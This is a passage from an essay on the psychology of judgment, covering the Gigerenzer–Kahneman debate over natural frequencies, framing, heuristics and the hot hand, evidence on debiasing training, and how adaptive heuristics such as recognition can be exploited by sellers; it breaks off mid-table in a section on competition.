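Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, argued that people can often reason well about probabilities if the numbers come in a suitable form. Their best-known example concerns breast cancer screening. In percentages, it goes like this:

- 1% of the women screened have breast cancer.
- 80% of women with breast cancer test positive.
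- 9.6% of women without breast cancer also test positive.

A woman tests positive. How likely is she to have breast cancer? Many people say something near 80%. Bayes' rule gives a much lower figure:

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078, or about 8%.

In a group of 1,000 women, ten have breast cancer, and eight of those ten test positive. Of the 990 who don't have it, 95 also test positive. So eight of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is again about 8%.

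Gigerenzer and Hoffrage call such counts natural frequencies because someone tallying cases one by one would end up with them. They make the problem easier because they already reflect the size of each group. Only eight women have cancer and test positive, for example, because cancer is rare. The 80% figure describes only women with cancer and doesn't show how few they are, so the reader has to multiply it by the 1% who have cancer. Writing "80 out of 100" instead of "80%" would therefore not help much.

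According to Gigerenzer's 1996 article, natural frequencies roughly tripled the share of people who reasoned in line with Bayes' rule, to about half. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby found a larger effect with a similar problem about a rare disease. Gigerenzer reports that 12% of their participants gave the Bayesian answer to the original version and 76% to a version with counts. When people also marked the cases on a grid of 100 squares, 92% answered correctly.

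Kahneman and Tversky accepted that counts help, and had themselves reported in 1983 that counts reduced conjunction errors in the heart-attack survey. They objected to Gigerenzer's word "disappear". Some visual illusions also vanish when someone draws a frame around the figure, and nobody concludes that the illusion was never real.

Kahneman and Tversky also doubted the idea of natural tallying, which suggests that people learn base rates well from experience. In an experiment by Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower, people diagnosed 250 imaginary patients one at a time and learned after each whether they were right. One disease was three times as common as the other. People later estimated how often each symptom meant the rare disease, and Kahneman and Tversky thought they answered as if the two diseases were equally common. Gigerenzer pointed out that Gluck and Bower had described base rates as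 underused rather than ignored, and that a later replication found no conclusive evidence of systematic neglect.

The evidence on formats therefore weakens the most pessimistic version of premise 1, that people cannot reason soundly about probability at all. But people often see risks given as percentages, and many get problems in that format wrong.

### What a description leaves out

Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, makes a related argument about framing. In the disease problem, the description of the certain option states that 200 people will be saved but omits the other 400, while the description of the gamble includes every outcome. Some readers infer that at least 200 will be saved. Gigerenzer cites several studies in which the framing effect disappeared when researchers added that 400 people will not be saved.

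A speaker's choice of words can also be informative. When a doctor says that 90% of patients are alive five years after an operation, the patient still needs to know how many would be alive without it. In experiments that Gigerenzer cites, between 80% and 94% of speakers described a treatment by its survival rate when few patients would survive untreated. A patient who takes "90% survive" as a recommendation is therefore usually right.

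This explanation cannot account for every framing effect. The dollar gambles in the last section gave people all the relevant information, yet most still chose the worse combination. Where the explanation does work, the problem is the listener's trust rather than their logic. A patient who treats the doctor's wording as advice reasons well as long as the doctor is trying to help, but someone with other aims can choose the same words.

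### Why ignoring information can improve prediction

Edge's *Smart Heuristics*, which presents Gigerenzer's research, describes how a fielder can catch a high ball by watching it and running so that the angle of gaze stays constant. The fielder ignores everything else, including the ball's speed, distance and angle, which could be used to try to calculate where it will land. Such rules save effort, and Gigerenzer claims that ignoring information can also make a rule more accurate.

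The reason is statistical. Suppose someone uses a sample of past cases to predict a new one, and we measure the error as the square of the difference between prediction and outcome. Averaged over all the samples they might have drawn, the error has three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias here means the gap between the truth and the rule's average prediction across all those samples, not a cognitive bias. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that no rule could predict. A flexible rule usually has low bias, because it can fit almost any pattern, but high variance, because it also fits the chance features of a particular sample. A simple rule usually has higher bias and lower variance.

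Suppose that the restaurants in a town average 4.0 stars, that one of them deserves 4.3, and that its individual reviews scatter around that value with a standard deviation of one star. One diner averages four of its reviews. This estimate has no bias, but its variance is 1/4, or 0.25. Another diner reads no reviews and assumes that every restaurant is average. This estimate has no variance, and its squared bias is 0.3², or 0.09. The second diner therefore has the lower expected squared error, and the first would need 12 reviews to do better. If both predict the next review instead, noise adds 1.0 to each of these errors, so the gap between them stays the same.

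The lazy rule works only because this restaurant is close to average. For one that deserves 2.5 stars, the squared bias would be 2.25, and four reviews would be far better than none. A heuristic fits its environment when conditions there, such as restaurants being close to average, make it accurate. Even for the 4.3-star restaurant, ignoring the reviews is not the best policy, because giving them a quarter of the weight and the town average the rest would reduce the error to about 0.07.

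Gigerenzer's group tested a rule called take-the-best, which chooses between two options using one good reason. Someone using it to judge which of two cities has more inhabitants checks cues one at a time, such as whether a city is a national capital or has a team in the top football league. They start with the cue that is most often right when it tells two cities apart. When they reach a feature that only one city has, they pick that city and ignore the remaining cues.

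In *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (1999), Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, the standard statistical method for weighing many cues. They used 20 sets of real data on subjects such as house prices and school drop-out rates. Each method learned from half of the data and then predicted the other half. Regression was right 77% of the time on the data it had learned from and 68% on the new data, while take-the-best fell only from 75% to 71%. Take-the-best was therefore slightly more accurate on the new data, even though it used an average of 2.4 cues and regression used 7.7.

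Investment provides a more practical test. An investor can divide money equally among the available assets or use a model to find the mix with the best balance of risk and return. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared equal division with 14 such models on seven sets of market data. None of the models consistently did better than equal division.

The models had too much to estimate. With 25 assets, a standard model needs 25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 figures for how pairs of assets move together. Each estimate contains some error, and the optimizer tends to put too much money into assets whose past returns were high by luck. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that, with parameters like those of the American stock market, the basic model would need about 250 years of monthly data to beat equal division among 25 assets, and about 500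 years with 50 assets.

Kahneman responds to this research in a note to *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Collins, in *Kahneman's optimistic view of the mind*, found Gigerenzer's name only in the book's index and notes, with just one note of any substance. In that note, Kahneman accepts that simple rules can be accurate with little information. But he objects that most of the support comes from simulations showing that the rules could work, and that there is little evidence that people use them.

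This is a strong objection if the question is how people think. It matters less if the question is whether using less information is always a defect. The simulations show that it isn't, even if nobody uses take-the-best. But they don't justify letting a wheel of fortune influence an estimate of African membership in the UN, because that adds irrelevant information rather than leaving some out.

### Anchoring as stopping early

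Resource rationality, as Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths describe it in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020), defines the best way to think as the one that maximizes the value of the resulting decision minus the value of the time and computation used to reach it. A person can therefore make predictable errors and still be thinking as well as anyone could with the same limits.

In their account of anchoring, people start from whatever number is at hand and improve it in small steps. Each step takes effort, and later steps achieve less than earlier ones. A sensible person stops when the next step is no longer worth the effort, which leaves the estimate a little too close to the starting number.

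Some made-up figures show the trade-off. Suppose the anchor is 100 units from the answer the person would reach with unlimited time. Each step halves the remaining gap, and is worth the effort only if it gains at least 10 units of accuracy. The first three steps gain 50, 25 and 12.5 units. The fourth would gain only 6.25, so the person should stop 12.5 units short. If accuracy becomes twice as valuable, a step needs to gain only 5 units to be worth the effort. The person should then take the fourth step, which reduces the error to 6.25 units.

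The theory therefore predicts that anchoring should increase with the penalty for taking time and decrease with the penalty for errors. Lieder, Griffiths and their colleagues found both effects in experiments that varied the two penalties.

The wheel of fortune result is harder to explain in this way. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect, although higher stakes should have led to more adjustment. Perhaps money helps only if people know in which direction to adjust. More basically, stopping early explains why people stay near their starting point but not why they would start from a number they know is random. The theory also needs independent evidence about how much time and effort thinking takes. Without it, a researcher could make almost any error look rational by assuming that thinking takes enough effort.

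### The hot hand

Basketball players and fans believe in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. In 1985, Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Tversky tested this belief on 26 Cornell players, each of whom took 100 shots. They reasoned that if there is no hot hand, a player who makes half of all shots should also make half of those that follow three hits in a row. They found no effect beyond chance and called the belief an illusion. Kahneman and Tversky still cited the belief in 1996 as an error that experience fails to correct.

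In *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (2018), Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo found a mistake in the reasoning. Three flips of a fair coin are enough to show it. The table lists the eight equally likely sequences and, for each, the share of flips immediately after a head that are also heads.

| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share that are heads |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | 2 | 100% |
| HHT | 2 | 50% |
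| HTH | 1 | 0% |
| HTT | 1 | 0% |
| THH | 1 | 100% |
| THT | 1 | 0% |
| TTH | 0 | none to count |
| TTT | 0 | none to count |

The average of the six percentages is 2.5/6, or about 42%, even though the coin is fair. Counting all the flips together gives the expected 50%, since four of the eight flips that follow a head are heads. The average over sequences is lower because heads that follow heads bunch together in the same sequences. HHH contains two of them but counts only once in the average, the same as HTT, where the only flip that follows a head is a tail.

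The Cornell study computed a percentage for each player, so it had the same problem. The distortion is smaller with 100 shots and streaks of three. A player with no hot hand who makes half of his shots should score about 46% after three hits, so a player who scores 50% has done better than chance. Gigerenzer reports that the original data showed a boost of 11 percentage points once Miller and Sanjurjo had corrected for this. That is roughly the gap between an average NBA three-point shooter and the very best.

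The correction leaves open the possibility that fans see far more streaks than there are. But for about three decades, researchers measured players and coaches against a faulty standard, and some took the coaches' disbelief as further evidence that the illusion was powerful.

### The "bias bias" and what the two sides agree on

Gigerenzer considers the hot hand one example of a "bias bias" among behavioural economists, who study how psychology affects economic choices. He accuses them of seeing systematic bias where there is "only unsystematic error or no verifiable error at all".

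One of his examples is a study in which 39 students estimated how many Americans die each year from 41 causes. They overestimated deaths from rare causes, such as botulism, and underestimated deaths from common ones. The researchers concluded that people exaggerate small risks and underrate large ones. In a later replication, Hertwig and colleagues analysed the data by both actual and estimated deaths. For the causes that people had estimated to be rare, the true figures were higher than the estimates, so people seemed to underrate small risks. Random error produces both results. For the same reason, tall men are, on average, taller than both their fathers and their sons.

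Gigerenzer sometimes defends people's intuitions by changing the question. Most people think that three heads and a tail (HHHT) is a more likely run than four heads (HHHH). He points out that in 20 coin flips, HHHT appears at least once about 75% of the time and HHHH only about 50%, so someone who thought the two equally likely could lose money betting on it. But in exactly four flips the two runs are equally likely, and Gigerenzer agrees that a gambler who expects tails after three heads is mistaken. Whether people have a bias or a good intuition depends on whether they have in mind exactly four flips or a longer series.

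Gigerenzer's main target is an argument for government nudges that starts much like the exploitability argument. It holds that people are systematically irrational, that their biases hardly respond to education, and that these biases are harmful, so governments should steer them. Gigerenzer disputes all three premises. Yet he also warns of "Big Nudging", the use of big data to manipulate people's goals and preferences on a large scale. The best-known critic of the bias literature evidently does not think that rejecting it makes people safe from manipulation.

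The two sides still disagree mostly about method. Gigerenzer complained in 1996 that "representativeness" and "anchoring" are labels that can explain any result after the fact, and he asked for models precise enough to be proved wrong. Kahneman and Tversky answered that researchers can measure resemblance by asking one group to rank outcomes by it, then compare those rankings with another group's rankings by probability. They added that useful principles in psychology have often outlasted premature attempts to model them. The two sides also disagree about when an answer counts as an error.

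The two sides agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both accept that heuristics often serve people well but fail in some conditions. They also accept that stating problems as counts makes many of them easier without removing every error, and that people tend to give base rates some weight, though often too little. Since the joint experiment, they have also agreed that small changes in the wording and the surrounding options can make a conjunction error appear or vanish. Premise 1 therefore holds in a conditional form: people depart from sound standards in particular conditions, which researchers can partly specify. The two sides still dispute how often those conditions arise outside the laboratory.

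## Whether biases can be trained away

Premise 2 of the exploitability argument is that people's departures from sound standards are stable and hard to shed. Researchers have tried three kinds of remedy, which the breast cancer screening problem from the last section can illustrate. A medical school can train doctors to turn the percentages into counts of women. A hospital can change the procedure, for instance by making doctors write down why their first diagnosis might be wrong. Or the laboratory can change the presentation by printing counts on its reports.

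These remedies depend on different people. A doctor keeps her training wherever she works, if she remembers it, while a procedure works only as long as someone follows it. Whoever writes the report or the sales page controls the presentation, so this remedy doesn't protect readers from a writer who wants to mislead them. Training therefore matters most to premise 2, and it is also the remedy researchers disagree about most.

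### Changing the procedure or the presentation

The best-known change of procedure is to "consider the opposite", which means asking why your first judgment could be wrong. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested it on people with firm views about the death penalty, who read studies for and against the claim that it deters murder. The researchers told some readers to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if its results had pointed the other way. The second instruction reduced bias much more, presumably because it gave people something specific to do.

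Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, report that considering the opposite reduces several biases, but that most debiasing studies test people right after the training, on the same type of task. Considering the opposite helps people who have overlooked evidence they could have thought of, but it won't teach Bayes' rule to people who don't know it.

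*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) illustrates a change in presentation with an example from earlier research on fuel economy. Over 100 miles, replacing a car that does 16 miles per gallon with one that does 20 saves 1.25 gallons, while going from 34 to 50 saves 0.94, even though the second change looks like the bigger saving. People see this more easily when the label gives gallons per 100 miles. The new label doesn't change how they think about miles per gallon, so they may well make the same mistake when an advertisement uses that measure.

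### What people learn from a course

Early attempts to train people out of biases mostly failed, but statistics courses did better. Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett tested one in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems* (1986). They telephoned students taking an introductory course, some at the start of term and others at the end, and said they were doing a survey about sport. One question was why the best new baseball player of the year usually does worse in his second season. A good answer is that an outstanding season is partly luck, which seldom repeats. The share of students who mentioned chance in some way was 16% at the start of term and 37% at the end.

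The students didn't know anyone was testing their statistics, so those who applied the lesson did so outside the classroom without prompting. Most still missed the statistical point after a term of teaching.

Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer tested a much shorter course in *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (2001). A computer program taught some people to put probabilities into Bayes' rule and others to translate the probabilities into natural frequencies, the counts described in the last section. Both groups could apply what they had learned to new problems. But the people who had learned to convert probabilities into counts for themselves improved more at first, and they kept more of the improvement when retested weeks later.

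The longest-lasting gains come from a whole term of teaching. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared 113 students on a critical thinking course at an American university with 284 students on other philosophy courses. The critical thinking course taught five rules, such as ignoring money already spent when deciding whether to carry on. Each rule had a rhyme, such as "If something impresses, it probably regresses." The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case, so that students would commit to the rule, then gave them harder cases for the rest of the term.

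Students then rated how strongly some facts supported a conclusion, from 1 (no reason to accept it) to 7. On the question about money already spent, where the right answer was 1, the average rating among students in the critical thinking course fell from 5.4 to 1.4. In the other classes it stayed at about 5.5. The course produced large gains on four of the five rules. The exception was the gambler's fallacy, which few students had committed before the course. Students' ratings of two sound arguments hardly changed, so they had not just learned to distrust every argument.

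Sixteen months later, students from the course still did better on new questions about the same four rules, but only 28 of them answered this survey. The students had chosen their own courses, and the survey had only one question for each rule. The questions also had the same format as before and came from the same researchers, one of whom had taught the course, so a former student could easily have guessed which lessons to apply.

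### An hour with a detective game

Morewedge and colleagues tried to reduce biases lastingly with a single training session. An American intelligence research agency funded the work and chose six biases that affect its analysts. In two experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people in Pittsburgh to watch a 30-minute video or play a computer game for about an hour. In the first game, the player looks for a missing neighbour and makes decisions that tend to bring out the biases. After each level, the player learns how biased those decisions were and gets practice problems with immediate feedback.

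The first experiment covered confirmation bias (looking for evidence that supports what you already think), the fundamental attribution error (explaining behaviour by personality when the situation explains it) and the bias blind spot, described below. The second covered anchoring, representativeness and the tendency to assume others think and feel as you do. The table shows how much people's average bias scores fell from their pre-training levels.

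| Experiment and training | Immediately afterwards | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1: game | 46% | 35% (8 weeks) |
| 1: video | 19% | 20% (8 weeks) |
| 2: game | 32% | 24% (12 weeks) |
| 2: video | 26% | 19% (12 weeks) |

Just under 200 people completed each follow-up. Some of the learning carried over to tasks the game had not taught. The first game covered three forms of confirmation bias, but the researchers tested six, and after eight weeks people did about as well on the untaught forms as on the taught ones. Immediately after training, people who watched the video were better at recognising and naming the biases, while those who played the game were better at avoiding them.

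These reductions probably overstate the effect of training, because neither experiment had an untrained group, and people may improve just by taking a similar test again. Korteling and colleagues describe a later experiment in which people who watched a video unrelated to biases were also less biased eight weeks later, though the games had a larger effect. They also dismiss the result for anchoring, one of the best-replicated biases, because people's answers to the different anchoring questions were too inconsistent to measure anything.

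### Whether trained students stop the race

Critics of debiasing, including Kahneman, have argued that people correct their biases when reminded to but not in ordinary life. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, tested this on business students in Paris, who booked sessions to play the missing-neighbour game. In a separate class, a different teacher gave them an unannounced business case. Because of the timetable, 182 of the students had played the game before seeing the case and 108 had not.

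The case put each student in charge of a motor-racing team that had to decide whether to race on a cold day despite a risk of engine failure. It copied the structure of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, with no clear pattern. Another showed the temperatures of races without a failure. Only someone who compared the two could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold. Students who already leaned towards racing had little reason to look beyond the first graph.

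Of the untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the trained ones. The difference is 13 percentage points, or 19% of the untrained figure. The journal's abstract, under the title *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, gives 19%, but the accepted manuscript gives 29%, which doesn't fit these numbers. Korteling and colleagues misread the 19% as the share of students who benefited, and called it too small to be substantial. The net change was smaller, about 13 students in every 100, which supports their argument.

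This is still the best evidence that a short session can improve a decision when nobody mentions bias. But the students were not randomly assigned, and those who played early may have been more careful. They scored slightly higher on a short test of reflective thinking, although the game could have caused that. The difference in decisions remained when Sellier and colleagues adjusted for these scores and for grades, and also when they looked only at the 50 students who played within a day of the case, among whom the two groups should have been most alike.

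The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Among the 57 students who had played the game six or seven weeks earlier, 63.2% chose to race. That is 9 percentage points below the untrained group, but with so few students, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

### What the reviews conclude

Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that measured whether the effects of debiasing training lasted at least two weeks or carried over to realistic tasks unlike the training. They found only 12, and 11 of those tested games or videos aimed at much the same few biases. Only the Paris study properly tested transfer to a realistic task. Korteling and colleagues concluded that there is too little evidence that training helps people make better decisions in real life.

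They also argue that biases come from how the brain's networks process information and from habits that helped our ancestors survive, so training is unlikely to remove them. Even if they are right about where biases come from, people can learn to correct for a tendency that never goes away, as drivers learn to allow for a mirror that makes cars look further away than they are.

A larger review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025), points to a real but small effect. It found 54 randomized trials with 10,941 participants. Across the 41 studies that measured how often students made biased judgments, the average improvement was 0.26 standard deviations, so the average trained student does better than about 60% of untrained students. All the trials had possible flaws in design or reporting, and there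 were some signs that failed trials had gone unpublished.

The effect is much smaller than those in the Pittsburgh experiments, partly because Swaryandini and colleagues compared trained students with untrained ones instead of with their own earlier scores. They also found representativeness hard to shift, whereas the Pittsburgh games and videos both seemed to reduce it a great deal. In *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, a post about the review, the researchers write that educational games worked better than lectures, which they attribute to practice with immediate feedback. Very short lessons can fail. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* reports that a four-and-a-half-minute video did not reduce the "easiness effect", in which simplified science makes readers too confident in their own judgment.

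Premise 2 is therefore too strong if it means that biases are fixed. It is roughly true of most adults, who have never had a term of practice with feedback and are unlikely to get one. Even the successful experiments did not test people on problems adapted to get around their training, whereas a manipulator could keep trying new approaches.

### The bias blind spot

People are also poor judges of whether they need training. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross found that people rated themselves as less biased than the average American, their classmates or other travellers at an airport. The usual explanation is that people judge others by what they do but look inward to judge themselves. Since biases mostly work outside awareness, people find none and conclude that they are being objective.

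Intelligence doesn't seem to help. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich found in *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012) that people with greater cognitive ability had, if anything, slightly larger blind spots. People who thought themselves relatively free of a bias were not generally less prone to it. Stanovich (2013) reports that intelligence has very little to do with "myside bias", the tendency to produce and favour arguments for one's own position.

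In *Bias Blind Spot* (2015), Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues tested whether the blind spot makes training less effective. They measured it by asking 297 people how prone they thought they themselves and the average American were to 14 biases. Some participants then read an article explaining the fundamental attribution error and how to avoid it, while others read an unrelated article. The training worked for most people but had no clear effect on those with the largest blind spots.

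Scopelliti and colleagues conclude that people who think they are unbiased resist correction, but these people may have had less to correct. In the study's own regression, among people who read the unrelated article, those with larger blind spots made fewer attribution errors.

A second experiment fits the idea of resistance better. People guessed the weights of household objects and could revise each guess after seeing someone else's. Those with small blind spots moved about 22% of the way towards the advice, and those with large ones about 16%. Giving advice less weight would be a handicap with a good adviser but might protect people from a bad one.

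### When experience teaches

Most people learn to make decisions by making them, without any training. For *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), the economist John List studied whether such experience reduces the endowment effect, in which people value something more once they own it. At a sports-card show in Florida, he gave each participant one of two collectables of similar value, chosen at random, and then offered to swap it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half should have swapped, because about half would have received the one they liked less. About 45% of professional dealers swapped, but only about 23% of non-dealers did. Non-dealers who traded often behaved much like dealers.

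People without the bias might be more likely to become traders. List ran a further experiment to check this and found that experience itself reduced the effect. Trading provides good conditions for learning. A dealer who overvalues his own cards soon finds out, because nobody buys them, and he gets many chances to do better.

Weather forecasters have similar advantages. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a few months can check whether it rained on about 70% of those days. A parole board may wait years to learn whether a released prisoner commits another crime, and it never learns what the prisoners it refused would have done. According to Morewedge and colleagues, forecasters judge the chance of rain well, while trained professionals making parole decisions do worse than very simple mathematical models.

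Lessons from experience often don't carry over to other subjects. According to the same review, weather forecasters are overconfident about general knowledge, and doctors are as easily swayed as patients by whether a treatment's results are presented as survival or death rates. There is some evidence of wider benefits. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Training Reduces Confirmation Bias in National Risk Analysts*, tested most of one European country's national risk analysts and a matched group of master's students. The analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students, even on questions unrelated to risk, and a single training session reduced it in both groups. But the analysts may have been less biased before they took the job.

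A customer who follows a chatbot's recommendation gets poor feedback on it. If the chatbot recommends a sponsored book, the customer can read it and find out whether it was good, but not whether the book they would otherwise have picked was better. They may never discover that the advice was slanted, so experience alone is unlikely to teach them to discount it.

### Boosting and nudging

In *Nudging and Boosting* (2017), Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff distinguish two ways to help people decide better. A nudge steers people's choices by changing how options appear, without removing any options or changing prices much. A boost builds a skill that people can use for their own purposes. Enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out is a nudge, and teaching them to work out what their savings will be worth at 65 is a boost. One way to tell them apart is whether the effect lasts after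 the policy ends. A nudge should stop affecting new choices, while people who have learned a skill should keep it.

Nudging and boosting rest on different assumptions about premise 2. Nudging takes biases as given and often relies on them. A pension default, for example, works largely because people tend to leave defaults alone. Boosting assumes that people can learn to decide better in a reasonable time, if only by using a better rule of thumb. It also needs their cooperation, which may be hard to get from people who think that only others are biased. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's two-hour course is a boost, and so is inoculation against manipulative techniques, which a later section covers.

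Nudging makes more sense than training for decisions that people make only once or twice in their lives, because they have no chance to practise. But it leaves them just as easy to steer as before. Some nudges rely on people's reluctance to change a default, and a company can use that reluctance to keep charging customers for a subscription they no longer want.

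## Why an adaptive heuristic can still be exploited

Premise 3 of the exploitability argument is that whoever knows how people's judgment goes wrong can use that knowledge against them. Most tests of heuristics don't settle this, because they take place in an environment that doesn't react to how people judge. When people guess the populations of cities, for example, the populations stay the same however they guess. But a seller who knows how customers choose can change what the customers see.

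In rock-paper-scissors, a habit that does no harm against one opponent can be exploited by another. Suppose the loser of each round pays the winner $1, and one player always plays rock. She breaks even on average against an opponent who picks at random, and no other strategy would do better. But an opponent who has noticed her habit can play paper and win $1 from her every round.

In game theory, a strategy's exploitability is the difference between what careful play could guarantee and what the strategy gets against the best possible reply. Careful play in rock-paper-scissors guarantees breaking even on average, so always playing rock, which loses $1 a round to paper, has an exploitability of $1 a round. A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses an average of only 25 cents a round to someone who always plays paper. Nobody can exploit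 a player who picks all three equally often at random, but that player also wins nothing on average from an opponent who always plays scissors. A strategy that protects against clever opponents can therefore win less than other strategies would against weak ones.

A heuristic likewise has two kinds of loss:

- Its average loss is what it costs people across the situations they ordinarily meet.
- Its worst-case loss is the most it can cost them in any situation that an opponent is able to create.

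Claims that a heuristic is ecologically rational are usually about its average loss, while premise 3 is about the worst case. The worst case depends on what the opponent can do as well as on the heuristic. In commerce, the opponent's gain may also differ from the victim's loss. In the e-book experiment, for example, the sponsored books were no worse on average than the others.

### Buying recognition

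Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002), in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, describe what may be the simplest heuristic of all: people who recognise only one of two options infer that it ranks higher on whatever they are judging. Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About two-thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly chose San Diego. All of the Germans had heard of San Diego, but about half had never heard of San Antonio.

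The validity of this recognition heuristic is the share of correct inferences among the pairs in which a person recognises only one option:

validity = right / (right + wrong)

On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the average validity among 20 residents of Berlin was 0.95 for the sizes of the largest Indian cities, 0.81 for Italian provinces and 0.64 for seas.

High validity can make ignorance useful. Goldstein and Gigerenzer imagine a girl who has heard of 50 of the 100 largest German cities, with a recognition validity of 0.8. When she recognises both cities in a pair, she picks the larger one 60% of the time, and when she recognises neither, she guesses. About 50.5% of all pairs contain one city she recognises, and the other two kinds of pair make up about 24.7% each. Her expected score is therefore

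0.505 × 0.8 + 0.247 × 0.6 + 0.247 × 0.5 ≈ 0.68

Her elder sister has heard of all 100 cities and can never use the heuristic, so she scores 60%.

The recognition heuristic works because newspapers write more about large cities, and people recognise the names they read. For German cities, the number of articles in the *Chicago Tribune* correlated 0.70 with population and 0.79 with how many Chicago residents recognised the city. Recognition correlated only 0.60 with population, so it followed newspaper coverage more closely than city size. This gives anyone who can influence what people read an opportunity to exploit the heuristic.

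Some invented numbers show how an advertiser could use it. Ten brands of phone charger are ranked from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). A shopper recognises brands 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8. There are 25 pairs in which she recognises only one brand, and the recognised brand is better in 20 of them, so the validity is 0.80. The makers of brands 9 and 10 then advertise until she recognises those too. Now there are 21 such pairs, and the recognised brand is better in only 10, so the validity falls to 0.48, slightly worse than a coin flip, even though the chargers and her rule haven't changed.

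A shopkeeper could exploit her without advertising. To sell brand 8, he only needs to display it beside brands 3, 6 and 7, which are all better but which she doesn't recognise. The rule's original validity of 0.80 is an average over all 25 pairs, and he has picked three of the five in which it fails.

Goldstein and Gigerenzer point out that a firm may prefer to buy recognition instead of improving its product. Their example is Benetton, a clothing company whose advertisements showed shocking images, such as a dying AIDS patient, and gave no information about the clothes. Oliviero Toscani, who made the advertisements, reported that they made Benetton one of the five best-known names in the world.

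Goldstein and Gigerenzer also showed how easily exposure can create misleading recognition. In four weekly sessions, sixteen Munich residents judged which of two American cities was larger. Some pairs in the last session included one city they had first seen in the experiment and one they had never seen. In these pairs, they picked the city from the experiment 74% of the time. On questions repeated from the first week, their accuracy fell from 74.8% to 71.3%. The drop and the sample were both small, but nobody had designed the exposure to mislead them.

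How much damage an advertiser can do depends on how strictly people follow the rule. In another of Goldstein and Gigerenzer's experiments, students learned that German cities with a top football team tend to be large, but they still chose a recognised city without a team over an unrecognised one 92% of the time. Later studies found more flexibility. *Challenging some common beliefs* (Bröder and Newell, 2008) cites one in which other knowledge affected the choices of half the participants, even in conditions that suited the heuristic. The economist Phillip Nelson argued in the 1970s that good firms have more to gain from advertising, because satisfied customers come back. If he was right, recognition can still be informative when firms advertise.

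### The money pump

Economists have long used an extreme example of exploitability to argue that preferences should be consistent. A woman prefers painting A to painting B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap she prefers. She owns C. A dealer gives her B in return for C and $1, then A for B and $1, then C for A and $1. She owns C again and has $3 less. The dealer can repeat this until she has no money left, which is why economists call her a money pump.

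Even when her preferences are circular, the trick works only if the dealer can offer all three paintings, nobody else offers her the same swaps for less, and she doesn't notice what is happening.

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, searched for evidence of money pumps. They found 107 articles on the subject but no demonstration that anyone had continually exploited a real person in this way.

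Arkes and colleagues also looked at preference reversals, where people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Suppose someone prefers gamble A to gamble B but values A at $3 and B at $5. A trader can sell him B for $5, swap it for A, and buy A back for $3, for a profit of $2. Of the 1,036 articles they found, only four tested whether reversals cost people money in this way. In one of those experiments, the rate of reversals fell from 33% to half that after three rounds of such trading, and to below 5% after nine. In another, a group that had made 55 reversals made only one after three trades. In a third, the number of reversals did not drop, but their average cost fell by 39%.

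This is good evidence that people stop making a mistake when somebody repeatedly and openly takes their money for it. The experimenters' trades followed one another directly, so the loss was easy to see. A customer who pays too much for a warranty in March and sells an old phone too cheaply in October gets no such clear feedback. Arkes and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for costs does not show there are none, since hardly anyone has looked.

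They add that inconsistent choices can be the right ones. In a model by the biologists Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer, an animal chooses between feeding places that differ in food and danger. At some levels of energy reserves, the choices that give it the best chance of surviving the winter form a circle, like the woman's preferences for paintings. This does the animal no harm, because nobody controls which pairs of feeding places it faces.

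### What competition prevents and what it leaves

The woman with the paintings would be safer if there were a second dealer. Laibson's lecture slides *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (2018) give a simpler example. Someone who believes that eating an apple will save their life would pay $10 million for one, but in a competitive market they pay the same as everyone else. If they believe that only one farm's apples will save them, and the farmer knows it, the farmer can charge them far more.

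Laibson also works through a case in which a man is wrong about his own future behaviour. The man has 3 units of food for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after. Each day he gives every later day half the weight of the present one. Today he therefore wants equal amounts on the two later days, and he assumes he will still want that tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, he wants to eat more that day and leave less for the last. The table shows his food for the three days as he trades.

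| | One trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After trading on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
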